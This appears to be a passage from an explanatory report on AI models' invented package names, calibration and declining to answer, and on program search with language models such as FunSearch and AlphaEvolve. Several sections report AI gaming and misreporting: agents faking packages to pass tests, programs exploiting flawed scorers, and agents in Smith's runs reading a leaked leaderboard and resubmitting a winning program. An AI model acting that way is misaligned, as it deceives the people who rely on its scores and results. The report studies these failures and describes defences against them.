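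This limits the value of asking the same question again. A name that changes each time is a warning sign, but one that stays the same could still be invented. Asking another company's model isn't a reliable check either, because all five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same names.

### Stated confidence and declining to answer

In their published guidelines, OpenAI and Anthropic already ask their models to admit uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks a confident right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

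A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Models from early 2025 were poorly calibrated on difficult questions. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues asked models to give a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 70 percentage points for every model. A model that is right 8% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure would have a gap of 82 points. The best models now answer most of these questions correctly, which narrows the gap even if they sound as sure as before, so a smaller gap doesn't show that they have become better at recognising the questions they get wrong.

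AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in November 2025, takes away a point for each wrong answer, roughly as Kalai and colleagues propose. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining or answering in part. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 26%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered the most questions correctly, so a model that gets more answers right isn't necessarily better at declining questions it can't answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had the lowest rate of invented packages in Churilov's test, though the differences there were much smaller.

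Declining more often doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for almost a third of Churilov's questions, and so had the smallest share of answers with an invented package. But it invented a larger share of the packages it named than any other model did. Some of the questions it gave no usable code for may not have needed any, so the missing code may not always mean that the model lacked an answer. A model that recommends nothing never invents a package, so when Djire and colleagues tested ways to reduce invented names, they also scored whether the model's recommendations were useful.

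Models can sometimes recognise their own mistakes when asked. Spracklen and colleagues showed models real and invented package names and asked whether each was valid. GPT-4 Turbo identified 89% of its own invented names, and 89% of its warnings were correct. If the test had equal numbers of real and invented names, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the real ones. In everyday use, far fewer names are invented. At 4.4%, the average in Churilov's test, GPT-4 Turbo would flag 3.9 invented names and 10.5 real ones of every 100 names, so almost three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. Looking up the name and reading its page would be more reliable.

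Matter found that agents were more honest when they had an easy way to report failure. He built a simple agent with a direct rule against faking packages and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna faked the package in any of the 16 runs. The same change worked in Repo2Run, an existing system, only after Matter also rewrote its instructions to emphasise passing tests less. The clinic manager can do something similar by telling the model that "I don't know of a package for this" is an acceptable answer.

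## How well models optimise when a program scores each proposal

In optimisation, a program can score each candidate a model proposes before anyone relies on it, so a wrong answer usually wastes only a little computing time. Models working this way have improved on the best known answers to problems that experts had studied for decades. However, simple search methods often do about as well as elaborate ones, and a flawed scorer can give a useless candidate a record score.

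### Three ways to use a model

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) surveys three ways to optimise with a language model, and the clinic manager could use any of them for the rota.

In direct optimisation, the model writes out a whole grid itself, a program counts the broken rules and measures the gap in weekend shifts, and the model receives the score and tries again. OPRO, a method from 2023, shows a model its earlier solutions with their scores. It worked well for improving the wording of instructions given to a model. But on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, simple rules of thumb beat every model beyond about 20 variables, and the rota has 224. OPRO used GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which are long out of date. A small model that researchers trained for the purpose in 2025 came within 1–8% of the best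 answers on seven types of hard problem.

Alternatively, the model can write the problem down for a conventional solver, turning "nobody works more than five shifts a week" into an inequality. The solver then searches for an answer and can prove that no better one exists, but the proof applies only to the problem as the model wrote it. Peran and colleagues report that only 21–31% of failures are coding errors, which an error message can reveal. Other mistakes produce a program that runs without errors but solves the wrong problem. In a test with several interacting rules, the solver could solve 91.1% of the programs that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote, but only 0.5% of the programs described the problem correctly. For Claude Opus, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%.

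Changing a number in a rule and checking whether the answer changes can catch such mistakes. This check raised Claude Opus's score from 22.6% to 31.1%. For example, the manager could lower the weekly limit from five shifts to three. Eight people could then cover at most 24 places a week, and the clinic needs 28, so the solver should report that no rota exists. If it produces one anyway, either the weekly limit or the two-person minimum is missing.

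In the remaining form, the model writes a new program that makes rotas, usually through program search. Peran and colleagues compare the three forms roughly as follows.

| | Model proposes answers | Model writes the problem for a solver | Model writes new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of problem | About 20 variables or fewer | Up to millions of variables | Depends on the program |
| Use of the model | Many calls | 1 to 10 calls | Many calls at first, then none |
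| Guarantee | None | Best possible answer, if the model wrote the problem correctly | None |
| Best use | Small problems, wording of instructions | Problems with clear rules | Discovering algorithms |

The solver suits the clinic best, because the clinic's rules are easy to write as inequalities and the manager can count the shifts afterwards. Program search is more useful for problems that are too large for a solver, or that come up so often that a faster program is worth the effort of finding it.

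### How program search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind. A person gives it a scorer, a starting program and usually a skeleton, which is the part of the program that stays fixed. For the rota, the skeleton could fill the shifts one at a time, and the part that changes could be a short function that ranks the staff for the next shift. The starting version might rank everyone equally. The search then repeats the same few steps:

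```
store = [starting program and its score]

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = two programs from store, favouring high scores
    child   = new program that the model writes after reading parents
    run child on every test case, with a time limit

    if child crashes, runs out of time or breaks a rule:
        discard child
    else:
        score = average result over the test cases
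        add child and score to store

return the program in store with the best score
```

The test cases for the rota could be last year's fortnights, each with its own leave requests. Testing on many fortnights favours programs that also work on new ones, rather than those that happen to suit a single fortnight.

FunSearch labels the two parent programs in order of score so that the model can continue the improvement from one to the next. It also divides the stored programs into separate groups, called islands, because a single group can fill up with variations on one idea. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining islands.

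Searching for a program instead of the answer itself keeps the candidates short. In one of the mathematical problems, a few lines of code generated a collection of more than 200,000 vectors. People can also read a short program and learn from it.

### What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found

A cap set in n dimensions is a collection of points, each a list of n numbers that can be 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large, so ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of doing so.

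FunSearch was much more reliable on bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. In this version, each item must be placed as it arrives. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's programs did this only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise left more space for later items. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's program used 0.03% more. Every run beat the baseline.

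People also contributed during the search. A program from FunSearch raised the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program, noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted FunSearch to symmetric solutions. This much smaller search raised the bound to 2.2202.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can change whole codebases instead of one function. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result for about 75% and improved on it for 20%. One new algorithm multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Matching a known result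 means that the search reached expert level, but a user with one of those problems could have found an equally good answer in the literature.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses outside the company. The logistics firm FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% over its previous, heavily optimised solution, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. Google, which is bringing AlphaEvolve to businesses through its cloud service, did not report how many projects failed, so these successes don't indicate what a typical customer would gain. Peran and colleagues also point out that outside researchers cannot repeat the results that depend on Google's own systems.

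### Simpler methods on the same budget

A new record doesn't prove that the search method was good, because a simpler method might have found the same program. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests this with two baselines. The first, repeated sampling, gives the model the same request many times and keeps the best program. The second, a sequential method, asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random few of those that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when choosing what the model sees.

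They compared the baselines with three specialised systems: ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program-search system from Sakana AI; AIDE, built for machine-learning competitions; and ADAS, which designs ways of calling a model to answer questions. Each method had the same budget, for example $20 per mathematical problem. The table shows how often each baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve or AIDE.

| Problems | Specialised system | Repeated sampling | Sequential method |
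|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten hard optimisation problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The sequential method did well throughout, but repeated sampling did badly in the machine-learning competitions, perhaps because those programs need several rounds of correction. On the mathematical problems, ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours, while both baselines finished in one to three because a computer can work on many independent attempts at once.

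Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. AlphaEvolve's published results are better than the sequential method's on five of the nine problems. In the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions and the baselines found 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap doesn't show that its search method is better.

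*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system outperformed two rivals, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. The tests did not compare these elaborate program-search systems with repeated sampling.

Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, measured how much the evolutionary part adds. Least squares is the standard way to fit a formula to data, by minimising the sum of the squared errors. The usual programs are slow because they are cautious enough to work on almost any data. Using ShinkaEvolve, which Lange helped to create, they searched for faster programs for particular kinds of data. On particle-physics data with a million rows, the new program took 20.7 seconds, compared with 41.4 for the best existing method.

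In a separate test, 200 rounds of evolution produced a program 1.71 times as fast as the starting one, while the best of 200 independent samples was 1.48 times as fast. The evolved program was therefore about 1.16 times as fast as the best sample, and most of the gain came from asking the model many times and keeping the best result. Conventional tuning did nearly as well when experts had carefully chosen the settings it could adjust. Most of the new programs recombined techniques that specialists already knew.

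Each search cost about $10 and typically took around three hours. A new program that saves 20 seconds per run must be run 540 times to make up for three hours of computing. Pirazzini and Lange put the break-even point at between 500 and about 70,000 uses, depending on the data and the method the program replaces. A laboratory that fits the same kind of data every day could reach that, but somebody with a single dataset would do better with an existing program.

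In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested a different addition to the basic loop. An agent had to follow the scientific method by writing a hypothesis, predicting the score, changing the code, testing it and explaining any difference from the prediction. Its task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agent's program scored 0.842 and the standard tool STREME scored 0.803. The agent's program also ran 11 times as fast as STREME.

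Smith then tested ten versions of the loop, most with part of the procedure removed, and compared each with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model. Seven did no better than the independent attempts. The full scientific procedure did worse, even though the model processed seven to eight times as much text. The most successful version gave the agent only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and its own last attempt, but its advantage disappeared on realistic data that the search had not used. On that data, its best program scored 0.874 and the best from a single attempt scored 0.876.

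Smith tested one model, GLM-4.7, on one biology problem, which is too little to support the broad conclusion that agents extract what the model learned in training and do not reason beyond it. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture also counts against that conclusion. Smith's narrower result is more convincing, because Smith registered the main comparisons before running them and then published findings that undermined the original design.

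### What people give the search

If different search methods reach similar results, other parts of the set-up must matter more. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by rewriting one of the nine mathematical problems so that the search covered a larger class of functions. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 on the original version, where lower is better. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the new version with the same $20 budget, an improvement about twenty times as large.

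Hints in the request also affect the results. One problem is to pack 26 circles of any size into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with its standard request, which includes expert advice such as placing circles carefully at the corners, but in only one of three with a plain description. Gideoni and colleagues also cite *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In that work, a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem could decide whether the search improved on a known result or got stuck.

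The example code a model sees has a similar effect. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, found that example code and the instructions attached to it influenced a model's programs more than any other part of the request. They then gave models strong existing algorithms as examples and used a very simple search, which changes one program at a time and keeps the better version. Compared with six more sophisticated methods, this approach had the best average rank in five of six settings. By contrast, when Pirazzini and Lange gave models a basic starting program and little context, 200 samples produced nothing better than that program.

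Searching the web can supply ideas that the model lacks. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve on predicting the properties of molecules. Over 100 rounds the score rose only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program came from the first generation. Their system, DeepEvolve, looks for relevant research before each change, and it reached 0.815. Its gains on nine problems ranged from 0.4% to 666%, but the largest came from circle packing, where the starting program worked reliably for only one number of circles. A percentage gain is therefore not very informative unless the starting program is decent.

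Preparing a good set-up can take much longer than the search. Google DeepMind wrote that it set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scoring needed to get valid solutions. The clinic manager would face a smaller version of this problem, since "a fair share of weekends" could mean equal numbers of shifts, equal numbers of free Sundays or something that staff have never put into words.

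### How many attempts are enough

If a model has a 5% chance of writing a working program on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Repeated sampling is therefore a strong baseline when scoring takes little compute.

The scorer also has to pick out the programs that work. Suppose it passes all of them and wrongly passes 2% of the rest. On average, 50 attempts then give 2.5 working programs and 50 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.95 faulty ones that pass, so about 28% of the programs that pass are faulty. More attempts don't lower that share, because the numbers of working and faulty programs grow in proportion. On a harder problem with p = 0.005, the same scorer would pass about four faulty programs for every working one. A second, independent check that also misses 2% of faulty programs would cut the 28% to less than 1%.

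The 92% chance of success in 50 attempts is too high if the attempts resemble one another, as replies from the same model often do. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, still averages 0.05, but only because the model knows a workable approach to half of the problems. Each attempt succeeds 10% of the time on those problems and never on the others. Fifty attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the overall chance of success is about 50%. Another 50 attempts would barely change it. Showing the model a different starting program or a relevant paper might do more, because it could lead the model to an approach it would not otherwise have tried.

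### Slow and noisy scores

FunSearch's results took around a million programs, which is practical only if a computer can score each one quickly. The team typically used 150 processors for scoring. These could score a million programs in under five days at one minute each, but would take about nine months at one hour each. If the clinic manager scored each rota by how satisfied staff were after working it, there would be 26 scores a year.

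Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best with a fast scorer, a score that shows degrees of improvement, and a skeleton in which only one part has to change. Scoring a proof only as right or wrong doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to succeeding, so the search has no improvements to build on. Pirazzini and Lange dealt with a milder form of this problem by giving partial credit to programs that solved only some of the test cases, which kept ideas that were close to working in the search.

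When scores are noisy, keeping the highest of many also selects for luck. Suppose that 50 programs each have a true accuracy of 50%, and that the scorer tests each on 100 questions. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest will be about 61 on average. The search will appear to have found an 11-point improvement, even though all the programs are equally accurate.

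Gideoni and colleagues had ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling design ways of using a small model to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning designs' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, and all of them did worse than simply asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. They recommend testing every design briefly, then retesting the most promising on more questions. Retesting the top fifth takes about half as much evaluation as testing every design thoroughly. When they combined this with a more robust way of comparing designs, repeated sampling did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

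Running time is also noisy, because other work on the same computer slows a program down. Pirazzini and Lange therefore ran the new program and the starting program alternately, three times on each test case, and used the median ratio. On several occasions, programs still ranked differently when timed again under quieter conditions.

### Programs that exploit the scorer

A search favours high-scoring programs, including those that exploit a gap in the scorer. If the rota's scorer measures only how evenly weekend shifts are shared and doesn't check that enough people are working, a program that leaves the clinic empty every weekend gets a perfect score.

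Smith took programs that agents had improved on a small artificial test and scored them on realistic data. In one run the realistic score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the score on the artificial test kept rising. Another search produced a program that scored above 1 on the artificial test but found no patterns in real data. The best program on the realistic data came from a run that had reached only 0.836 on the artificial test. Repeated sampling could fail in the same way, because picking the highest scorer from a large enough pool of independent attempts could also select a program that failed on real data.

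Agents can also bypass the test. After a temporary data leak, agents in two of Smith's runs read the study's leaderboard and submitted copies of an earlier winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

Even rare cheating matters in a search, because a search makes many attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, whether or not it cheated. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of cheating, at least one of 50 attempts would cheat about 39% of the time. With a 4% chance, this would happen about 87% of the time.

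The most useful protection is a final test on data the search has never used, which Smith and the least-squares study both included. Pirazzini and Lange also hid the timing code and the test cases from the model. Even then, a program may work only on the kind of problem it was scored on. One of Pirazzini and Lange's programs beat every baseline on data of other shapes and sizes, but failed when they asked for more precision than the search had required. The manager could score rotas on the first nine months of last year, keep the last three for the final test, and read a few of the winning rotas before using one.

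### Choosing which experiments to run

When each score takes a lot of computing, good results depend on choosing what to test. *TasteVal* (October 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, which might, for example, require training a model several times with different settings. A language model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent wrote the programs so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same computing budgets.

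With 40 hours on a graphics processor, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline. The best agent cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Across 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, the compute multiplier, the benchmark's measure of efficiency with computing time, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 (a rate of 1.8-fold a year) and has doubled every three months since then (a rate of 16-fold a year).

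These tasks suit automatic scoring because the results are easy to verify and each experiment fits on one processor. The researchers had already chosen the problems, and the gains came from small and moderate adjustments rather than new ideas. *rTaste* (2026) looked at an earlier stage of research by asking models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most proposals were sound, but most either tested the paper's claims or extended it in ways many researchers would have thought of, and few opened up a new direction.
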